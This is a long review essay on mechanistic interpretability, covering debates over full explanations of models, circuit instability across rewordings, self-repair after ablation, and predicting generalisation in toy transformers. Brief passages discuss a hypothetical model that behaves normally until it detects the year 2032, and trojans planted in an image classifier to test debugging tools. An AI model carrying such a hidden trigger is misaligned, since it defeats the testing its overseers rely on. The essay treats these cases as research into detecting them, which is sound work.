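Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambitious work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He called people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and wanted something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track, and he bet strongly that it would be able to diagnose problems reliably within five to ten years. He considered the work urgent because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as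 early as 2026 or 2027. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) reported a similar hope from his colleague Olah.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that this goal can be fully achieved. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model about a billionfold. They also say researchers only assume that a model's reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp.

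The size of a large model is a strong argument against any short explanation of the whole model, but a weaker one against extensive documentation that people consult as needed, as engineers do with programs too big for anyone to remember. Much of a model's size may also go into storing facts, and someone could understand how it looks up a fact without listing them all. But a summary that leaves out the details could miss a rare and dangerous exception.

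The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, takes a third position. It wants a full explanation but doesn't require that people can read it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network's output has some property, such as being catastrophic. This answers the objection about human memory but creates a hard mathematical problem, because the general aim is for these estimates to be at least as good as those from running the network on random inputs.

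ARC cares about such estimates because random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that these failures can become much more common when the inputs change, giving the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The experiments he described used transformers with only one to four layers, so ARC's approach is also far from covering a large model.

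In October 2026 Hilton wrote, in response to Cammarata's essay, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *Media Monitor* gives this figure without a unit, and it is best read as a rough judgement that almost everything remains unexplained. It can't be a measured share of tasks, since nobody has a complete list of them. If it meant the share of neurons with a tested description, agents could raise it quickly. If it meant parameters, 0.01% of a trillion-parameter model would be 100 million, nearly as many as GPT-2 small has in total, and researchers don't fully understand GPT-2 small either. The figure is compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable, because a label for each neuron wouldn't explain how millions of them work together. It also doesn't imply that full understanding, which ARC is trying to achieve, is impossible.

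Other researchers, including Nanda, Engels and colleagues in their December 2025 statement, would settle for much less than a full explanation. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He wants to use several methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe, so that none has to be complete.

The web agent shows the appeal of this approach, since a probe direction corrected most of the hallucinations without anyone knowing how the model produced them. The drawback is that a developer using that direction would have had to test it to learn that changing the format of a list weakened it.

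## How circuits change when the wording of a task changes

People can use one rule to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", however the sentence introduces Mary and John. Researchers who search for circuits usually assume that a model also uses one mechanism per task. They generate prompts from several templates, average each connection's score across them, and report the result as the task's circuit. If the model handles some wordings differently, the averaging hides this, and the circuit may not explain what the model does with a wording the researchers left out.

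Wu and colleagues examined this assumption in June 2026. They distinguished three ways the results of circuit searches can vary. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates. Rephrasing variance is the change in the circuit when they reword the task. Sample-wise variance is the spread in a circuit's faithfulness score across prompts.

### Measuring overlap

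The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have 150 distinct connections between them, so they score 50/150, or 0.33. The index can therefore look low even when half of each circuit is the same.

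Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing a singular or plural verb, in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 connections and shared 164 of the 1,302 distinct connections across both, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 17 connections and have an index of about 0.01.

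Some of the variation between circuits comes from the search itself. EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, multiplies a signal's total change between two prompts by the output's average sensitivity to it. Suppose the signal moves by ⅓, then 1, then ⅓ over three equal steps, and the output changes by the same amount as the signal in the first and last steps but doesn't respond in the middle one. The signal changes the output by ⅔, but EAP-IG estimates 5/3 × ⅔, or about 1.11. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, multiplies the change in each step by the sensitivity in that step, and gets ⅔. When they repeated the search on different samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from CEAP overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG did, and often more. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

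### Two groups of templates

Rephrasing made a much larger difference. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts built from a set of templates. They made the circuits large enough that faithfulness scores were, on average, within 0.2 of 1. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M, another small model.

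People can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, so Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They add that nobody can reliably predict how altering a known circuit will affect the model's behaviour on an unfamiliar template. This goes somewhat further than their evidence, because the templates they tested on GPT-2 small formed only two groups. If most new wordings belong to known groups, a short list of circuits could cover most of the task. It is harder to tell which group a new wording belongs to without searching for its circuit, and Wu and colleagues say that the field has no principled way to do this.

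Wu and colleagues also tested one prompt's circuit on another prompt. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its activations for a contrasting prompt, which calls for the other verb form. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. With the circuit from the "senators" prompt, it gave the wrong form 0.22 more probability than the right one. They describe this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction, but a circuit that did nothing would probably also leave the model favouring the wrong form, because the contrasting prompt calls for it. Transfer worked much better the other way round. With the circuit from "The teachers the parent", the model favoured the right form on the "senators" prompt by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model, even though the overlap was only 0.126.

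Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse models, which are trained to use few of their parameters, might have to reuse one circuit for every template. They tested this with models trained on Python code. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Making the sparse models sparser increased the overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks, so the models may simply have been using each component for more purposes.

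### Why some prompts get extreme scores

Wu and colleagues are much less worried about sample-wise variance, since the extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a small number. For one agreement template, most prompts had good scores, but one was about 20 away from the ideal of 1. Averaging over different prompts couldn't have caused this, because they had found a separate circuit for every prompt. The absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model's own preference was weak.

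They also explain why a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of a weak preference. As a preference gets stronger, the most important connections contribute much more, while the others change little. Suppose the connections in the circuit contribute 9 on one prompt and the rest contribute 1, so the circuit captures 90% of the total. On a prompt with a weaker preference, the contributions might be 1 and 0.8. The circuit would then capture only 56%, even though the amount it misses has fallen from 1 to 0.8. This supports their view that the variation is mostly harmless when judging a circuit's overall quality, though a small error can still reverse a weak preference.

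### Using a circuit on another version of the task

A low overlap doesn't establish that a circuit will fail on a new wording, so a direct test is better. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran such tests for four tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote 32 versions of the tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, some sentences about Mary and John became passive, and others gained a third person. For each pair of versions, they took the circuit found on one and measured its faithfulness on the other. They counted a drop in faithfulness as a failure only if it was larger than sampling noise could explain.

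| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most of these pairs come from entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in each box and then has to say what one box contains. Some versions differ only in which object the question asks for. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts where that object was the answer, but 0.27 where the answer was the eighth object. This is a serious failure, though it comes from asking about a different object rather than from rephrasing the question.

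If only one of two circuits works on the other's version of the task, that circuit may contain everything the other version needs and more. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, while the two-number circuit worked only for sums of two. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's versions. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one, and 0.45 for those that worked in neither.

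Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score high on faithfulness even when it mixes different mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a single circuit using equal numbers of prompts from both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits. Someone who thought the prompts were all one task could not have told from these scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

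The researchers propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. A clustering algorithm groups prompts for which the same connections seem to matter, and the researchers then find a circuit for each group. The algorithm perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, it also put most prompts from the two versions into different groups. The resulting circuits clearly worked on different versions in four of those pairs, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. On the other pairs, the algorithm was not consistently better than random grouping. It can suggest that a task involves very different mechanisms, but it can't yet reliably find subtler differences.

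### One head with different inputs

These tests show where a circuit stops working, but not what the model does differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the indirect object task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method traces the circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. For each important attention head, it identifies what they call signals, the pieces of information from earlier components that make the head attend where it does.

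The prompts used 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two distinct groups according to whether the right answer was the first or the second name, with no clear further grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups based on wording. Different prompt changes can therefore matter for different models, so a test that covers the important variations for one model may miss them for another.

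In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer to the output are called name movers. One of them had very different inputs depending on whether the answer was the first or second of the two names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that was automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover used this signal to find the name. When the answer was the first name, the name mover relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

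Franco and colleagues conclude that the head serves two different mechanisms. The evidence is suggestive, but a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that passed a test for fitting better than chance. Part of the difference may also have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit mostly tracks the position of the repeated name, which changes when the names swap places, so the signals could differ because the same rule is applied to different positions. This would not explain why the marking of a "second item" appears in only one of the two circuits.

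A similar pattern appeared across languages. Franco and colleagues gave the multilingual model mGPT the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but often with signals specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Comparing only the components would have missed the grouping by language.

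### Components, connections and neurons

Whether a circuit seems to change also depends on which parts of the model researchers count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used EAP-IG to select the most important 10% of the model's parts, once counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once counting individual neurons. They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit was made up of parts found in at least half of the circuits for the same task.

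For heads and MLP blocks, the median was 88.6%, but most of the shared parts were probably components that the model uses across tasks, so this figure doesn't show that each task has its own stable circuit. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits for other tasks did. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

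The result was the opposite for neurons. The median fell to 3.9%, but ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating those for other tasks. Two addition problems contain different numbers, so they may well activate different neurons even if the model adds them in the same way. The low median therefore doesn't have to mean that the model uses a new method for every prompt. Li and Subramani got similar results with sparse autoencoder features in one model, so switching from neurons to learned features didn't solve the problem.

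### An agreement circuit that mostly survived rewording

The best evidence for a general circuit comes from subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found two separate groups. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied this task in Pythia-1B, which has about eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They used sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb. For example, "The guard near the doctors" should continue with "is", not "are".

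Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject are strongly active when the subject is plural. The head carries this information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. The researchers chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand. They describe the circuit as the main route for this information, not the model's complete mechanism.

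To test the circuit, they replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. Sufficiency measures how far this moves the model's preference between verb forms, compared with switching the subject itself. On the original template, the preference for the correct form averaged 3.48 on a logarithmic scale, and switching the subject moved it to −3.48, a change of 6.96. Replacing only the circuit's activations moved it to −2.30, a change of 5.78, so sufficiency was 83%. They then changed the template but kept the same circuit.

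| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Opening word or short phrase | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase about a place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
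| Longer phrase before the verb | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit also worked with new vocabulary, scoring 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs. It scored between 78% and 89% on three other sentence structures and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. These are good results for a circuit that the researchers found using only one kind of sentence.

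The adverb was the exception. After "often", replacing the circuit's activations lowered the average preference only from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still slightly favoured the original verb form. Without the replacement, the model's preference for the right form was slightly stronger than without the adverb, so other parts of the model must have contributed more. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may be specific to predictions made just after a noun phrase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the circuit scored 80% on sentences such as "The guard that the doctor liked", which end in a verb.

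### Different algorithms or different components

A model could use different components for two wordings and still follow the same algorithm. Yao and colleagues saw something like this during training. Pythia-1B had learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of its training, when two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about number. By the end, a head in layer 13 carried most of it, although the model's accuracy had changed little. Both times, the heads carried the subject's number to the verb, so comparing the heads alone would wrongly suggest a new mechanism.

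Low overlap can also come from the search method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task, the average overlap was 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG alone found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 on average. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' two nearly separate circuits for the indirect object task both passed the usual test. High overlap isn't conclusive either, since one head can receive different signals and many tasks share general-purpose components.

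Replacing activations across wordings is a better test of whether two circuits follow the same algorithm. Yao and colleagues inserted the circuit's activations from sentences such as "The guard that liked the doctor" into sentences like "The guard near the doctors", which moved the verb preference 97% as far as changing the subject did. The two kinds of sentence must therefore represent the subject's number in much the same way at those points. Activations from the shortest sentences, such as "The guard", moved it only 59% as far.

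Differences between the prompts may help to reconcile the two studies of agreement. In "The guard", the subject is the last word, so the model can predict the verb without carrying the subject's number across other words. The same is true of "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "parent". In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to carry the number forward from "senators". This extra step means that some difference between the circuits is to be expected, even though both tasks can be called agreement. Wu and colleagues' templates include both kinds of prompt. The studies also used different models, and Wu and colleagues searched for a new circuit on each prompt, while Yao and colleagues tested whether one circuit kept working.

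So far, the evidence for different algorithms is strongest where circuits fail in both directions, as in Rai and colleagues' seven pairs, and weakest where researchers have measured only overlap. If a new wording changes the components but not the algorithm, someone who knows the algorithm can still predict the answer, but may be wrong about what ablating or replacing a component will do. For example, with the adverb, Pythia-1B still matched the verb to its subject, but the 18 neurons and one head did not control the verb.

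## How a component can act differently on new inputs

A component can lose its influence on new inputs, as Pythia-1B's agreement circuit did after an adverb. It can also work against the behaviour it seemed to support. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for which they trained 270 small transformers that behaved alike on familiar inputs but differently on new ones.

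### Two rules that training can't tell apart

The models had to label strings of parentheses as true or false. For a string of n symbols, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if

o(n) = c(n)

Under the nesting rule, it must also satisfy

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The difference o(j) − c(j) is a running balance. The nesting rule requires that it never fall below zero, so no parenthesis closes before its partner opens.

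| String | Running balance | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | Yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

The training data had 200,000 different strings, all like the first two in the table. Both rules give the right answer for every one of them, so the data don't determine which rule a model learns. That depends on other things, such as the number of layers and the random numbers the model starts with. Li and colleagues kept strings like the third, for which the rules give different answers, for testing.

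They trained models with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero during training, so those the model doesn't need tend to shrink. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models that differed in their starting parameters and the order of the training strings. All 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the kind they were trained on.

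### Three groups of models

The models labelled 1,000 new strings very differently. Sixty-six models, 61 with one layer and five with three, labelled every string true, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90% of the strings false, which is close to what the nesting rule requires, although only three models followed that rule perfectly. Unexpectedly, 18 one-layer models followed neither rule and labelled a string true if it began with "(" and false if it began with ")".

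Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than falling on a continuum between them. Their counts support this only loosely, because the three groups, defined this strictly, contain 112 of the 270 models, and the three-layer models were spread over a wide range.

Chance had a large influence. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the training strings changed a model's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Models often settled on the nesting rule long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so a developer who stopped training once accuracy on those strings levelled off could have ended up with a model that followed a different rule.

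### A shortcut left over from early training

The first-symbol shortcut would score about 75% on familiar strings, because it correctly classifies all the true ones, which must begin with "(", but only about half of the false ones. The 18 models scored at least 99%, so they must have used some other method on familiar strings and the shortcut only on new ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut comes from a "vestigial" circuit, one that helped early in training and that the model later learned to override on familiar strings without removing it. Weight decay should remove such circuits. Consistent with this, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay used the shortcut, while none of the 60 trained with weight decay did. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had also, at an earlier stage, matched the shortcut's accuracy on new strings. This evidence is indirect,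 since Li and colleagues didn't locate the circuit in the parameters.

Leftovers from training can mislead researchers in other ways. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how neurons that respond to only one class of output seemed promising units for explaining a network, until later work found that they harm its performance and are left over from early training.

### Two types of head that track nesting

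Li and colleagues next tried to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. The models give their answer at a marker after the last symbol, so they measured each head's attention from that marker to each earlier position. They called a position a violation if the running balance there was negative. They counted a head as tracking nesting if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

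Nearly all of these heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends with a negative balance, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. In "()))", which ends at −2, both types attend more to the third and fourth symbols. In "())(", which ends at zero, a violation-detecting head attends more to the third symbol, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three. Among models with at least one head that tracked nesting, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

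These heads were a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96% labelled most of the new strings false. Their absence was less informative, because about a third of the models that labelled most new strings false had no such head.

None of the one-layer models had one, and none learned the nesting rule. This makes sense because a transformer needs one step to work out the balance at each position and another to check whether any balance is negative.

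### Ablating the attention patterns

To test whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens. This removes the patterns, but a model could still check the nesting rule. One layer can average the symbols so far to determine whether ")" outnumbers "(" at each position, and the next can average those results to determine whether it ever did.

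In models with violation-detecting heads, the ablation made answers on the new strings less consistent with the nesting rule, as one would expect if these heads help to apply it. In models with sign-matching heads, the ablation made answers *more* consistent with the rule, so these heads had been suppressing it. Yet both types of head were more common in models that followed the rule. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, had the same effects in a weaker form.

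The string "())(" illustrates a possible reason. Its third symbol is the only one at which the balance is negative, and a sign-matching head moves attention away from it. If attention were spread evenly, that symbol would get its full share, and the later computation would have more evidence that the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings. They don't think the heads are leftovers, because weight decay made them more common.

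Some heads also changed type. A quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. For the ablation results, Li and colleagues had sorted the heads by what they did on the new strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce agreement with the nesting rule. A researcher who had seen only familiar strings therefore could not have used a head's type to tell whether it would support or suppress the rule.

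Testing the ablation on familiar strings would not have helped much either. The ablation lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, but it often substantially changed the answers on new strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablated circuit on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that leaves the answer unchanged on familiar strings could change it on a new kind of input.

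A simpler explanation, based on the task itself, doesn't require a backup to take over. Counting is enough to get every familiar string right, and a model can count with evenly spread attention. A model that checks both the counts and the nesting could therefore lose the nesting check and still do almost perfectly on familiar strings. Li and colleagues didn't identify the backup circuits, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

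Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of backups in a language model when they studied how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John". To their surprise, ablating all three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because eight backup name movers took over much of their function. The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that still work without them.

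McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time. After they ablated an attention block, a later attention block often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost.

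Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several families of models. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the right token with how far the score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than what the head had added, so the model did better without the head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair at a finer level too, between individual attention scores in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

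Part of this repair is a side effect of rescaling, not a response to damage. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. They traced another part to neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3.

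Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but came to think that much of it might be a side effect of the experiment. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input could produce, so the model was never trained to handle them.

### Dormant backups or constant counterweights

Two papers from 2026 describe the compensation differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to backups that become important only once the main components are gone. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers reduced the preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone.

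They also prove that no method that scores components one at a time in the intact model is guaranteed to find such backups. Neither a completely dormant backup nor a useless component has any effect in that model, so both get the same score. Gong and colleagues instead measure the effect of ablating each head twice, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed, and pick the heads whose effect grows most. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On eight other models, the heads they picked completed a circuit better than random heads did, but in three of the eight they did no better than the model's next strongest induction heads.

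Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already at work before any ablation. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, a decision that depends heavily on one or two neurons in each model. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to the value it has for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a later part of the model contributed to the right answer, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

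E(λ) = a + γλ

If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, because it pushes against the signal. For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, it contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is neutral. The part follows the same rule in both cases, although the two results alone would make it look as if a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others, typically to within 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary" and "John" task followed the same law, all as counterweights. But their main results come from a single task and from parts they selected because of a link between the parts' outputs and truth or falsity.

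The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. Gong and colleagues' known backups were already partly active before the ablation, together adding 0.57 to the preference for the right name, and this rose to 1.68 afterwards. Their contribution also grew gradually as more name movers were removed, which is roughly what a counterweight would do. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, researchers could detect much of the compensation by making small changes to the signal, without removing anything. But Li and colleagues' explanation also requires the compensation to become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and neither paper's main experiments test this.

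### What an ablation can prove

Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, because researchers only need to separate the important components from the unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Since repair is usually partial, those components should still stand out. This is a good reason to use ablation to find the main route to an answer on the prompts tested, but it doesn't help with a mechanism that matters only on other prompts, such as the first-symbol shortcut.

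An ablation that does have an effect is better evidence, but like any patching result, it holds only for the inputs tested. The remedy is to repeat the ablation on new kinds of input, which Li and colleagues could do because they had designed the new strings themselves. This isn't possible when the goal is to predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has thought of.

### Prediction without causal support

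For this reason, Li and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether they predict what a model does with unseen inputs. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same parentheses task, argued that interventions aren't the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair to how well painkillers work. A doctor can use this link even though dyeing someone's hair wouldn't relieve their pain. Similarly, a sign-matching head can indicate that a model has learned the nesting rule even if the head doesn't help apply it.

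How useful the indicator is depends on what else one knows. Li and colleagues tested several predictors on models they had held out. The presence of a nesting head had an AUC of 0.85 for picking out the models that followed the nesting rule. The number of layers, number of heads and amount of weight decay, which can be known without looking inside the models, reached 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the data used to fit the predictors, the training settings fell to 0.54, hardly better than chance, while the nesting head scored 0.73. This second result is the stronger argument for looking inside, since a developer's next model will often have settings that nobody has tried.

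The second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In training sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb was also the main clause's auxiliary, so a rule that moved the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moved the main clause's auxiliary gave the same question. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

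In 59 of the 79 models, Li and colleagues found heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. The rates they report imply that 45 of these 59 models favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the other 20. The difference is real but improves prediction only modestly, because predicting the main-clause rule only for models with such a head would be right for 57 models, while always predicting it would be right for 53. There is also less reason than with the parentheses to expect the head to predict the rule. The main clause's auxiliary always comes first in familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it could equally be picking out the first auxiliary.

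Ablating these heads changed almost nothing on familiar or new sentences. The English experiment is therefore another case where the model doesn't seem to depend on an indicator, but it doesn't show an indicator working against the rule. Li and colleagues present the suppression they found with parentheses only as proof that this can happen.

Prediction and causal support are useful for different things. A developer can use a sign-matching head as a guide to which model is most likely to follow the nesting rule, but trying to strengthen the rule by strengthening that head might well weaken it. Biderman and colleagues think an interpretation should provide both, by predicting when a model will cope with new conditions, when it will fail, and which interventions would change the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also expresses the hope that understanding a model's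 internals will make such predictions possible, but describes detecting these failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

### From toy models to large ones

The parentheses models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the English ones about 19 million, so all are much smaller than GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues expect single heads and random differences in training to matter less in larger models, which would make this kind of indicator harder to find.

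Large language models may pose greater difficulties than their size. Li and colleagues knew in advance which two rules a model might learn, so they knew what to look for in the attention patterns, and the first-symbol shortcut still surprised them. Nobody has such a list of candidate rules for most of what a large language model does. Li and colleagues could also check their indicator against hundreds of models trained on the same task, whereas a company may train only one model of a given size. A researcher who found a head in that model that seemed to track a rule would have no comparable models in which to check how often such a head goes with the behaviour.

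## Whether interpretability tools reveal failures on inputs nobody has sampled

Li and colleagues knew which inputs would make their parentheses models fail, but engineers who inspect a finished network rarely do. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted failures in an image classifier, then measured how well interpretability tools helped people work out what triggered them.

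### What a dataset leaves out

Many interpretability tools need a dataset. For example, researchers run pictures through a network to see which pixels affected each answer, or which pictures activate a neuron most strongly. Casper and colleagues point out that such tools can only show behaviour caused by features in the dataset. Suppose a classifier labels any picture containing a fork as a cicada, but the dataset contains no forks. The failure never occurs, so even a perfect explanation of every answer wouldn't reveal it, and neither would an ordinary test on the same pictures. If the dataset does contain forks, an engineer might find the problem just as easily by looking through the network's mistakes.

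The argument doesn't rule out reading a mechanism directly from the parameters, as Olah hopes to do, although gaps in the examples used to label neurons and features can carry over into that reading.

Casper and colleagues see more promise in feature synthesis. These methods start from an output, such as "cicada", and construct an input that produces it, so nobody needs a picture of a fork beforehand.

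### Twelve failures with known causes

Debugging tools are hard to grade on an ordinary network because nobody has a full list of its failures, so a tool that finds nothing may not have missed anything. Casper and colleagues therefore used trojans, which are behaviours they trained into the network to appear only when a trigger is present. Because they had chosen the triggers, they could mark each answer right or wrong.

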